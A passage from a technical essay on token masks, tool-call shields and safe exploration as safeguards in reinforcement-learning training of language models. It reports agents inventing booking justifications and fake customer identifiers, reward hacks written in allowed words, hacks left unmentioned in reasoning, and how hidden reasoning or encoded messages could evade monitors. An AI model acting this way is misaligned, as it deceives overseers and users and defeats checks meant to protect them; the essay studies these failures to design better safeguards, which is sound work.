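Suppose the model gives the best move a probability of 0.001, and its first 16 suggestions cover only four other moves, which together have a probability of 0.95. Those 16 suggestions had about a 1.6% chance of including the best move. If we exclude the four moves and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the best move's probability rises to 0.02, and the next 16 suggestions have about a 28% chance of including it.

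This mask is almost the opposite of a familiarity mask because it blocks the policy's most likely moves. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved both models' accuracy on 10,000 held-out chess puzzles. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the mask was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. In full games against Stockfish, the models trained with the mask chose better moves than those trained with GRPO alone.

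These results are some evidence against the second premise, that useful behaviour does not need improbable actions. Some moves worth learning were evidently too rare for ordinary sampling to find. But they were rare under the policy being trained, and a frozen base model might still have given them enough probability to pass a low threshold.

Zhang and colleagues note that the method needs a list of possible actions and a reliable way to check them, which many tasks lack.

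### Checking an agent's tool calls

A tool-using agent has a short list of tools, but their arguments can contain almost any text. Several research groups have built shields for tool calls. For example, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call while the model is writing it and can require an agent to authenticate a user before opening that user's records.

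*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from a written manual. In the main example, a company's travel manual requires staff to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into temporal logic and rules about tool-call arguments. A program then turns the temporal logic into a game, much as in the water tank example. A tool call is safe if the agent can still finish the task without breaking the manual's rules, whatever the tools return.

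The agent can't change this shield's allowed set by writing persuasive text, as it can with a reference-model mask. The shield tracks the calls the agent has made, so the agent can't unlock the booking tool just by writing that it has checked the distance. Anand and colleagues found that unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. MENTOR takes the reason for the trip from the original request, so an excuse the agent adds later has no effect.

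MENTOR has two versions. The prompt shield blocks a bad call, quotes the rule and suggests a call that would help. The token shield gives the same feedback but also masks tokens that would lead to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly in all five attempts on AgentOrca, a benchmark of procedures with written rules.

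| Agent | Bank: none | Bank: prompt | Bank: token | Healthcare: none | Healthcare: prompt | Healthcare: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |

Both shields helped every agent, but feedback alone worked better than feedback combined with changes to token probabilities. Anand and colleagues warn that a token shield can cause unexpected output if it doesn't fit the agent's exact format for tool calls. On another benchmark, where Llama 3.1 sometimes struggled to follow the feedback, the token shield raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Masking may therefore be most useful for agents that can't follow feedback.

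The prompt shield also helped commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64%.

In other systems, safety measures reduced performance more or improved safety less. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent's plan is likely to reach an unsafe state. In a test on a simulated household agent, it reports violations in 40.63% of runs and a completion rate of 59.38% without monitoring. When the researchers set the monitor to put safety first, the completion rate fell to 10.42%.

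*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each action against airline and retail policies. The same model also served as the planner and the actor. The table compares agents without a checker to agents whose checker had the policy in its prompt. Safe success means finishing the task without violating the policy.

| Model and domain | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, checker | Safe success, checker |
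|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet almost no tasks were completed safely. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one case, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. Agents invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. The interception rate very likely excludes most of these violations, so it is a poor measure of safety here.

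Agents in the study seldom succeeded after the checker blocked an action, but this low recovery rate is easy to misread because they seldom succeeded without interruptions either. Across the episodes with a checker, the success rate was 18.7% when the only interruptions were the checker's rejections and 21.3% when there were no interruptions. The clearer drawback was the extra computation, since agents with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

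Shields can also hinder harmless tasks. In an experiment with a small Llama model, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a shield refused 2.4 calls per episode when there was an injected attack and 4.6 when there was none. The model had not been given the rules, so some of these refusals were probably avoidable. In a larger comparison, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

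Blocking a call can make an agent more successful if the call would have ruined the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this for fixed checks that stopped agents from silently corrupting a database. But a block alone gives the agent no guidance on what to do next. Anand and colleagues found that agents under other guards often repeated the same blocked call, so MENTOR suggests an alternative and prevents an agent from finishing while a required step is missing.

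### Tasks with no rule and no model

One objection to shields is that open-ended work has neither a complete safety rule nor a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and Krasowski and colleagues say provably safe methods do not apply without one. Even with a model, the computation can become too large. One common way to calculate safe sets is impractical for systems with more than four state variables, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar explosion in the number of states for agents on realistic tasks.

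The best reply is that designers need a rule only for the harms they most want to prevent, and a model only of what that rule refers to. The water tank's shield contains nothing about the heater, which is what the agent has to learn about. Similarly, a shield that forbids payments without approval needs a record of approvals and payments, but not a model of the company's customers. Many organisations already have such rules in their manuals, and MENTOR shows that a language model can turn some of them into a working shield.

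This reply works best for tools with a narrow purpose. Even then, the translation of a manual can be wrong, and Anand and colleagues say that matching their test cases doesn't prove the translation captures every requirement. They also use a language model to interpret free-text requests and tool outputs, so the shield can act on a mistaken reading. A general tool such as a command line is harder to shield, because one call can do almost anything the computer permits. A rule against `git show` would have stopped the agent in the Django case, but the agents Gui tested went on to search the rest of the file system. Restricting which files an agent can read covers all those routes without predicting the commands.

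Some reward hacks have no clear point where a rule could apply. Code that recognises the visible tests is written with the same editing tool as a legitimate solution, so detecting it requires judging the code itself. A made-up finding in a written report may involve no tool call, in which case MENTOR would not check it.

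## Whether a mask changes the policy or only what it shows

The safety case's third premise requires the mask either to stay on or to have taught the policy to behave as if it were on.

A masked policy can look safer than it is in three ways:

- Unexpressed preference: the policy still gives high scores to forbidden tokens, and the mask removes them before sampling.
- Substitution: the policy does the same harmful thing in words the mask allows.
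- Unwritten computation: the policy works out what to do in its internal activations and never writes the reasoning down.

### Why training leaves a forbidden token's score alone

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's scores in proportion to the reward and to the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability. Under a mask with allowed set $A(s)$, if the policy samples token $a$, that derivative is

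$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)}{\partial z_b}=\begin{cases}\mathbb 1[b=a]-\pi_{\text{mask}}(b\mid s)&\text{if }b\in A(s)\\[2pt]0&\text{if }b\notin A(s)\end{cases}$$

The gradient is zero in the second case because a forbidden token's score does not appear in the formula for the masked probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores and a reward of 1. When the agent samples the first action, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without a mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with a mask that forbids the third action. The paper also proves that the gradient computed with the mask is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

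The forbidden action can still become less likely, because its probability also depends on the other scores. Suppose all four scores start at 1, and training raises the first allowed action's score to 5 and lowers the other two to −1. The forbidden action keeps its score of 1, but its unmasked probability falls from 25% to about 2%. This drop reflects only what the policy learned about the allowed actions.

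Even this indirect effect disappears where the mask leaves only one token. That token has a masked probability of 1, so its derivative is $1-1=0$ and no score changes. In the earlier `git` example, top-p allowed only `status` when the reference model was confident. If the policy scores `push` higher than `status` there, training at that point never corrects it.

A neural network complicates this, because it computes all its scores from shared parameters. In a typical language model, $z_b=w_b\cdot h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is a vector that summarises the context and $w_b$ is a vector of weights for token $b$. Rewarding an allowed token $a$ pushes $h(s)$ towards $w_a-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the allowed tokens' weight vectors, weighted by their masked probabilities. The forbidden token's score then changes roughly in proportion to

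$$w_b\cdot(w_a-\bar w)$$

Rewarding one token raises a forbidden token's score if the forbidden token resembles the rewarded token more than it resembles the allowed tokens on average. Rewarding a policy for skipping slow tests could therefore raise its score for deleting them, even if a frozen mask blocks deletion throughout training.

Huang and Ontañón also tried sampling from the masked policy but updating the unmasked one. This gives each forbidden token's logit a gradient of $-\pi(b\mid s)$ times the reward, so positive rewards lower it. The policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training period to master the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. The method would also do less for a language model trained with GRPO. The advantages in a group average zero, so at the first token, where all the responses share the same context, the gradients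 on a forbidden token's logit roughly cancel.

### Taking the mask off

Huang and Ontañón trained agents on µRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. On every step the agent picks a unit to command by choosing a square, and most choices are invalid because the square is empty. The mask allowed only valid units. The table gives the average return over four runs, where 40 means gathering everything nearby. The last column is for agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 for each invalid action instead of a mask.

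| Map | Mask kept | Mask removed | Empty squares picked per episode, mask removed | Penalty instead of mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the two largest maps the agents wasted at least three-quarters of their steps once the mask was gone. But they had learned something about which units were valid. On the largest map they picked a valid unit up to a quarter of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random pick. The penalised agents, by contrast, almost never picked an empty square, but on the three larger maps they hardly gathered anything.

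Invalid moves in this game achieve nothing, so the agents had no incentive to make them. A forbidden reward hack would earn reward if the policy could use it, so the game results probably overstate how much a mask would teach a policy to avoid one. Those results are consistent with the result for TrufLL, whose policy for photographs wrote incoherent text without its mask.

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem with safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone with the filter on, using controllers trained with and without it. The controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly because the filter kept changing its actions, while the one trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately. However, they warn that an agent trained with a filter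 may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

The way training assigns credit helps explain this dependence. Usually, the agent proposes an unsafe action, the filter substitutes a safe one, and training credits the reward to the unsafe proposal. The agent can therefore learn that proposing unsafe actions works well. A token mask avoids this mistake because the policy never samples a forbidden token, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid those tokens either.

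Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The equivalent for a token mask is a penalty on the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to forbidden tokens:

$$m(s)=\sum_{b\notin A(s)}\pi_\theta(b\mid s)$$

A penalty of $\lambda m(s)$ lowers each forbidden token's score at a rate of $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,(1-m(s))$, which restores the gradient that the mask removed. But this gradient is largest for tokens the policy would have been fairly likely to write without the mask and close to zero for rare ones, so a preference that appears only in unusual contexts would mostly remain.

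Good performance with a filter is not evidence of safe behaviour without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter during training does not lower the performance the agent eventually reaches. In its experiments, agents trained with a filter matched or beat unconstrained ones. But these results apply to the agent and the filter together. When the filter blocks an action, the agent's reward does not depend on what it would have done without the filter, so the reward cannot show whether the agent has learned caution or relies on the filter.

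### The same act in allowed words

Suppose a coding policy gives probability 0.4 to rewriting the tests with a forbidden command, 0.1 to rewriting them with an allowed one, and 0.5 to an honest attempt. Masking the forbidden command immediately cuts the hack rate from 50% to about 17%. But if the hack always earns the reward and honest attempts succeed one time in ten, further training will favour the allowed hack. The hack rate can then end up near 100% without any forbidden tokens, so a monitor that checks only for the forbidden command will not detect it.

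The clearest evidence that training can hide a behaviour without removing it is a Google run in which the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and they cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there.

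In the passage that Cheng quotes, suspicious features of the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the features are an imperfect measure of hacking, but it suggests that most of the change was extra unmentioned hacking.

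Google's penalty lowered the reward for responses whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut, which taught the model to leave the mention out. A mask, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the text means, and it gives no extra reward for omitting such mentions.

The hack still earns reward under either the penalty or a mask, so training will reinforce any version of it that avoids the penalty or passes the mask. Training with the penalty reinforced hacks that the reasoning didn't mention, and training with a mask would reinforce hacks written in words the base model finds likely.

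A mask could also accidentally suppress admissions of hacking. Programmers seldom write that they are going to make a test pass without fixing the bug, so a base model may assign low probability to such a sentence even when the code itself is ordinary. The mask would then block the admission but allow the hack. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen, but it is easy to check by computing the base model's probabilities for admissions in existing transcripts.

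If the problem is common, designers could apply the mask only to tool calls and finished code and leave the reasoning unrestricted. The reasoning could then still state a plan to do something the mask forbids, which would help a monitor. However, the reference model would have to score actions without seeing that reasoning, or the policy could use it to make forbidden actions look likely.

### Computation that never appears in the text

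A mask acts on tokens after the network has computed their scores, so it cannot affect a plan that the policy forms in its activations or remove a sentence that the policy never wrote. How much this matters depends on how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models are losing several of the properties that help monitors catch them. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working.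 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

Models' control over their written reasoning has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little of it in frontier reasoning models and treated this as reassuring. But the trend is not uniform. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any newer model, and that nobody noticed this control at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet.

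In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. A better base model gives a more accurate mask, because it can tell more precisely which tokens are ordinary in a context. But the policy trained from it can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where the mask doesn't apply.

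The allowed text can also carry hidden information. If the mask allows two equally suitable words at 300 points in an answer, the choices between them can encode 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text. An absolute threshold of 0.01 allows fewer than 100 tokens at each step, so a hidden message can carry at most about 6.6 bits per token. This limit is not evidence that models hide information this way.

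Further training may restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. This stage needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a monitor. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, monitoring improved for all three. Reasoning could in principle be informative in this sense but unreadable to people, and a mask might help by keeping the wording ordinary.

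### Limiting actions or shaping motives

Some alignment researchers argue that developers should focus less on restricting a model's actions and more on shaping its motives. They note that training rewards actions, and that many different motives can produce the same actions. A model motivated to help and a model motivated only to score well may write identical code in every training task. If developers then block some high-reward actions, training will favour whatever gets round the block, which could include deception. Shaping motives need not block any high-reward actions, so it creates less pressure to find workarounds.

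A mask does create such pressure, but through the tokens it allows. Suppose the mask forbids a hack until the policy has written a comment calling the tests obsolete, and the policy writes that comment 5% of the time. Responses with the comment earn 0.9 on average because the hack is then available, while the others earn 0.1. Training will reinforce the comment because more reward follows it, even if the policy doesn't understand the mask.

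The strongest reply is that a mask that is always on doesn't have to change the policy underneath. If the mask blocks every version of a harmful act, a policy that would otherwise take it cannot, and designers don't have to do the difficult work of finding out what the policy would do without the mask. The pressure is also weaker than under a penalty in one respect, because a penalised policy can try a forbidden act many times and learn when it gets caught, while a masked policy can never try it.

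This reply is sound when a harm can happen in only one way, such as a payment that must go through one tool. It is much weaker for reward hacks, many of which can be carried out using only likely tokens. If the mask is always on, the policy does not need to learn to avoid harmful actions, but safety then depends entirely on the first premise, and the weights cannot be released.

Shaping motives has also had poor results. In the experiments described earlier, neither character training nor inoculation stopped models from hacking. Those experiments are a somewhat unfair test of inoculation, because its main purpose is to stop hacking from spreading into worse behaviour elsewhere. Even so, neither result is evidence that developers could drop limits on actions and rely on motives.

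### A test that separates limiting from hiding

Researchers could directly measure the policy's unexpressed preference for forbidden tokens, because the policy scores every token before the mask removes any. During training under the mask, they would record $m(s)$, the probability that the unmasked policy gives to forbidden tokens. They would compare it, in the same contexts, with $m(s)$ for the starting model and for a copy trained without a mask.

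Averaging $m(s)$ over all tokens would be misleading. If $m(s)$ is 0.9 at the one point in a 10,000-token run where a hack begins and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.00009. The measurement should therefore focus on the points where earlier, unmasked runs turned towards a hack. It would also be misleading to treat any forbidden token as evidence of a hack. A policy with $m(s)=0.0001$ at every step has a 63% chance of writing at least one forbidden token in 10,000, but most such tokens would be harmless oddities.

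The next step is to run the same trained weights with the mask on, with it off, and with its threshold lowered to a tenth. Hacks have to be counted from what the code does, since the reasoning may not mention them. Switching the mask off also allows tokens that are improbable under the policy itself, which can spoil long answers. A further run with a mask based on the policy's own probabilities would exclude those tokens while still allowing any that the policy strongly prefers.

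| $m(s)$ where hacks begin | Hacks, mask on | Hacks, mask off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Few | The policy avoids the hack without help |
| High | Few | Many | The mask hides a preference that training left in place |
| Low | Many | Many | The policy hacks in allowed words |
| High | Few | Few, but the output falls apart | The policy depends on the mask for basic competence |

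Loosening the mask shows how close the policy is to the boundary. If hacks become much more frequent when the threshold drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the original setting is safe only by a narrow margin, and a slightly different prompt might be enough to let hacks through.

A low hack rate with the mask off is reassuring only if the sample is large. Even with no hacks in 3,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%, which was roughly the LeetCode model's initial rate before hacking took over. Researchers could therefore continue training without the mask for a while and compare the policy with a fresh copy of the starting model. If the previously masked policy starts hacking after 10 updates and the fresh copy takes 80, masked training has moved the policy closer to hacking.

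None of these runs would detect computation the model doesn't write out. To test for it, researchers could repeat the task while preventing the model from writing any reasoning. If it hacks just as often, it doesn't need written reasoning to find the hack, so innocent reasoning in the other runs is weak evidence that the policy is behaving well.

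## Safe exploration and the regions a cautious learner cannot reach

A frozen mask never allows more actions, whatever the policy learns. In safe exploration, which robotics researchers have studied for over a decade, the learner instead starts from a few states it knows to be safe and adds others as it gathers evidence. Unlike a shield, this approach doesn't require knowing the dangers in advance. But there are proven limits on which states such a learner can reach, and they help explain the drawbacks of a mask.

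### Keeping a way back

Most algorithms that guarantee thorough exploration assume that a learner can get from any state to any other, and can therefore recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is false for most physical systems, since a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. They define safety as keeping the ability to return. The learner leaves a home state $s_0$, follows an exploration policy, and receives a recall at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

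$$\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\ge\delta$$

The probability of getting back accounts for both chance and the learner's uncertainty about its environment. If the only way home is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal, the learner has a 50% chance of getting back, even though a way home exists.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of allowed actions cannot always capture this kind of safety. Suppose a shortcut has a 2% chance of stranding the learner each time. With $\delta=0.9$, the learner may take it five times but not six, so the list would be wrong whether it allowed the shortcut or forbade it. A token mask can in principle avoid this problem, because a language model's state includes everything written so far. But predicting text does not require lowering an action's probability as the risk accumulates, and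 repeating an action tends to raise its probability.

Finding out whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. They tested it on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell, a measure of how much the rover learned.

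| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more, but raising the requirement from 0.70 to 0.98 cut what it learned by almost four-fifths.

### How the safe set grows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proves stronger guarantees for a simpler problem, in which one trial does not affect the next. One of its applications is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for spinal injuries. Each choice $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, and every trial must have a value of at least $h$.

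Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs at least one choice that is known to be safe. It also assumes that similar choices have similar values, so that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$ for a known constant $L$ and a measure of distance $d$. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of an unknown function, gives each choice an estimated value and a margin of error that is smaller near past measurements. Let $l(x')$ be the estimate for a safe choice $x'$ minus its margin of error. A new choice $x$ joins the safe set if, for some such $x'$,

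$$l(x')-L\,d(x',x)\ge h$$

SafeOpt tests choices that might be the best and choices that might enlarge the safe set. A simpler version that only pursued high values sometimes got stuck, because it skipped mediocre choices at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to a learner that has to travel between states. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, a state must pass three tests to join the safe set:

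- Evidence from a known safe state bounds its risk, as in the inequality above.
- The learner can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The learner can get back from it to the current safe set, passing only through states that meet the first condition.

The third test, for returnability, would exclude a crater with a flat floor and steep walls, where a rover could stand safely but never leave.

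Repeating the expansion until no new state passes gives the reachable safe set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, where $S_0$ is the starting set and $\epsilon$ is the remaining measurement error. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a choice $\hat x$ with

$$f(\hat x)\ge\max_{x\in\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)}f(x)-\epsilon$$

The maximum is taken only over the reachable safe set, and they say no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best choice overall. In their tests on synthetic functions, an unconstrained algorithm found values above the best safely reachable one, but some of its trials were unsafe. For SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues prove that the learner finds the whole reachable safe set, up to the measurement error, and has a high probability of never entering an unsafe state.

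In a simulation on Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version without the return test soon got stuck. However, the theorem doesn't cover this run, because Turchetta and colleagues used a margin of error of about 1.4 standard deviations, and the theorem's formula requires several hundred standard deviations for a 5% chance of failure.

### A corridor with two safe regions

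Suppose a robot is in a corridor with positions 0 to 10 and can move one position at a time or stay put. Each position has a safety margin, and the robot breaks if it enters a position where the margin is negative. The robot knows that the margin changes by at most 1 between adjacent positions, and it can measure the margin exactly where it stands. It starts at position 0, which it knows is safe. The last row gives the lowest margin each position could have, given what the robot can measure at positions it has already certified as safe.

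| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Guaranteed margin | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

The robot can certify positions 0 to 4. Position 5 is safe, but as far as the robot can tell, the margin there might be −0.5, so it never goes there and never finds out that the whole corridor is safe.

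Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each move that ends at position 2 and 10 for each move that ends at position 9. Over 100 moves, the cautious robot goes to position 2, stays there and earns 99. A robot that knew the corridor was safe would go to position 9 and earn 921, including 1 for passing position 2. The cautious robot misses 822, or 89% of the possible reward.

A better algorithm would not help. A second corridor could be identical up to position 4 but have a margin of −0.5 at position 5. The robot's measurements from the left would be the same in both corridors, so any rule that takes it to position 9 in the first would break the robot in the second.

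Smaller steps can help, because the robot needs $m\ge\epsilon+L\times\text{step}$ to advance along a stretch with a constant margin $m$. It could cross the narrow part in half-length steps if its measurements were exact, but no step would be small enough if the measurement error were above 0.5.

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same problem with two separate safe regions in a space of robot controllers. If SafeOpt starts in the region without the best controller, it cannot reach the other. *GoSafe* (2021) also proves convergence only to the optimum of its safely reachable set, which may not contain the global optimum.

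### What caution costs in recent methods

Recent methods still begin with something known to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conservative fallback policy. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. If the total reaches the safety budget, the fallback takes over immediately. The learner also gets a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain. As its model improves, the forecast becomes less pessimistic and the fallback intervenes less often.

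On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER stayed within the safety constraint throughout training and earned about twice the fallback's reward by the end. Wendl and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, even if that policy lies outside the initial safe set. But the constraint limits an episode's expected cost and does not forbid particular states. The proof also assumes a safe fallback, a fresh start for every episode, and known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change.

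*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) likewise assumes a known safe start and bounds the time needed to learn the dynamics to a given accuracy. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), exploration ends when it can neither expand the safe zone nor reduce the model's uncertainty any further. The paper reports no constraint violations on classic control tasks.

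Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of caution most directly in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. Their simulated robot had to cross dangerous ground where its moves were partly random. The table gives results over 425 runs per method.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring randomness | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Strict margin of error | 70.35% | 6.82% |
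| Margin loosened when stuck | 88.47% | 9.88% |

The third method cut its margin of error by 1% whenever the robot had no safe target left, down to a fixed minimum. This raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3. The robot continued by accepting more risk, without new evidence that the ground ahead was safe. Lowering a mask's threshold whenever training stalls would be a similar trade-off.

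### Frozen, reset and evidence-based masks

A frozen mask corresponds to a safe set that never grows. It also gives a weaker guarantee than a real safe set, because it admits actions that are likely under the reference model, whether or not they have been shown to be safe.

Developers can expand the set of permitted actions by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, as is done in some language-model training runs. The set then grows towards actions that resemble rewarded ones, as in the earlier example of skipped and deleted tests, without any evidence that the added actions are safe.

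Suppose the reference model covers only positions 0 to 4 of the corridor. Rewards train the policy to move right, and this tendency carries over to position 4, where the mask blocks the move.

| Mask | What admits a new action | First corridor (all safe) | Second corridor (position 5 breaks the robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Forgoes 822 | Stays safe |
| Periodically reset | The policy has come to favour it | Can collect the reward | Can break the robot |
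| Evidence-based | A check that bounds its risk | Collects the reward only if someone can check position 5 from outside | Stays safe if the check is sound |

The nearest thing to an evidence-based mask for language models is the method of Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*. It starts with a reference policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is acceptable and a new policy $\pi_t$ trained for reward, and combines them as

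$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ limits how much more likely an action can become, much like $1/q$ in a quantilizer, but the method sets $\beta$ from data. It takes past responses whose harm is known, weights each by how much more likely the combined policy makes it, and adds an allowance for one unseen response that is as harmful as possible. It then raises $\beta$ as far as it can without the estimated risk exceeding the user's limit.

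Suppose 10 of 1,000 past responses from the reference policy were harmful. The combined policy makes those 10 twice as likely on average, the weights of all 1,000 responses still add up to 1,000, and the largest possible weight is 5. The estimated risk is $(20+5)/1005$, or about 2.5%. If the largest possible weight were a million, the estimate would be 99.9%. An ordinary mask can make a 20-token command up to $10^{26}$ times as likely, so such a mask would almost never pass this test without a further limit on frequency.

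Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed 32-symbol sequences, a stand-in for molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. With control, the failure rate followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit. A 60% failure rate is tolerable when a failure only wastes a test, but not when it deletes someone's files. The guarantee covers only average risk, and the practical version estimates some of the weights.

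This method relies on responses the reference policy has already produced. To unblock an action that the reference model almost never takes, designers would have to try it, preferably in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). At 3,000 harmless trials per action, enough to bound the rate of harm at about 0.1%, testing 1,000 actions would take 3 million trials, a small number compared with the 100 million attempts in Reflection AI's training run. But the checks have to measure harm independently of the proxy reward. If passing the test suite counted as evidence of safety, the mask would come to allow hacks that exploit the tests.

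### The assumptions that language lacks

Even 3,000 harmless trials are evidence only about contexts similar to those tested. Safe exploration extends this evidence to new contexts by assuming smoothness, but small changes in text can have huge effects. The command `rm -rf ./*` empties the current directory, while `rm -rf /*`, which differs by one full stop, tries to delete every file on the computer. If the first has a safety margin of 1 and the second a margin of −1,000, then $L$ must be at least 1,001 per character. A margin of 1 is then too small to guarantee the safety of any other command, even one character away, and the learner cannot take a smaller step because tokens are discrete. A learned measure of similarity might put these two commands far apart, but the guarantee would still need a proven limit on how fast harm can change with distance.

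A base model can't be assumed to be a safe starting policy, because its training text includes mistakes and malicious instructions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that two recent methods for learning safely without outside help assume a strictly safe policy, periodic resets and observed safety costs. A sandbox can be reset, but a deployed agent may not get any resets, and some reward hacks have safety costs that nobody observes.

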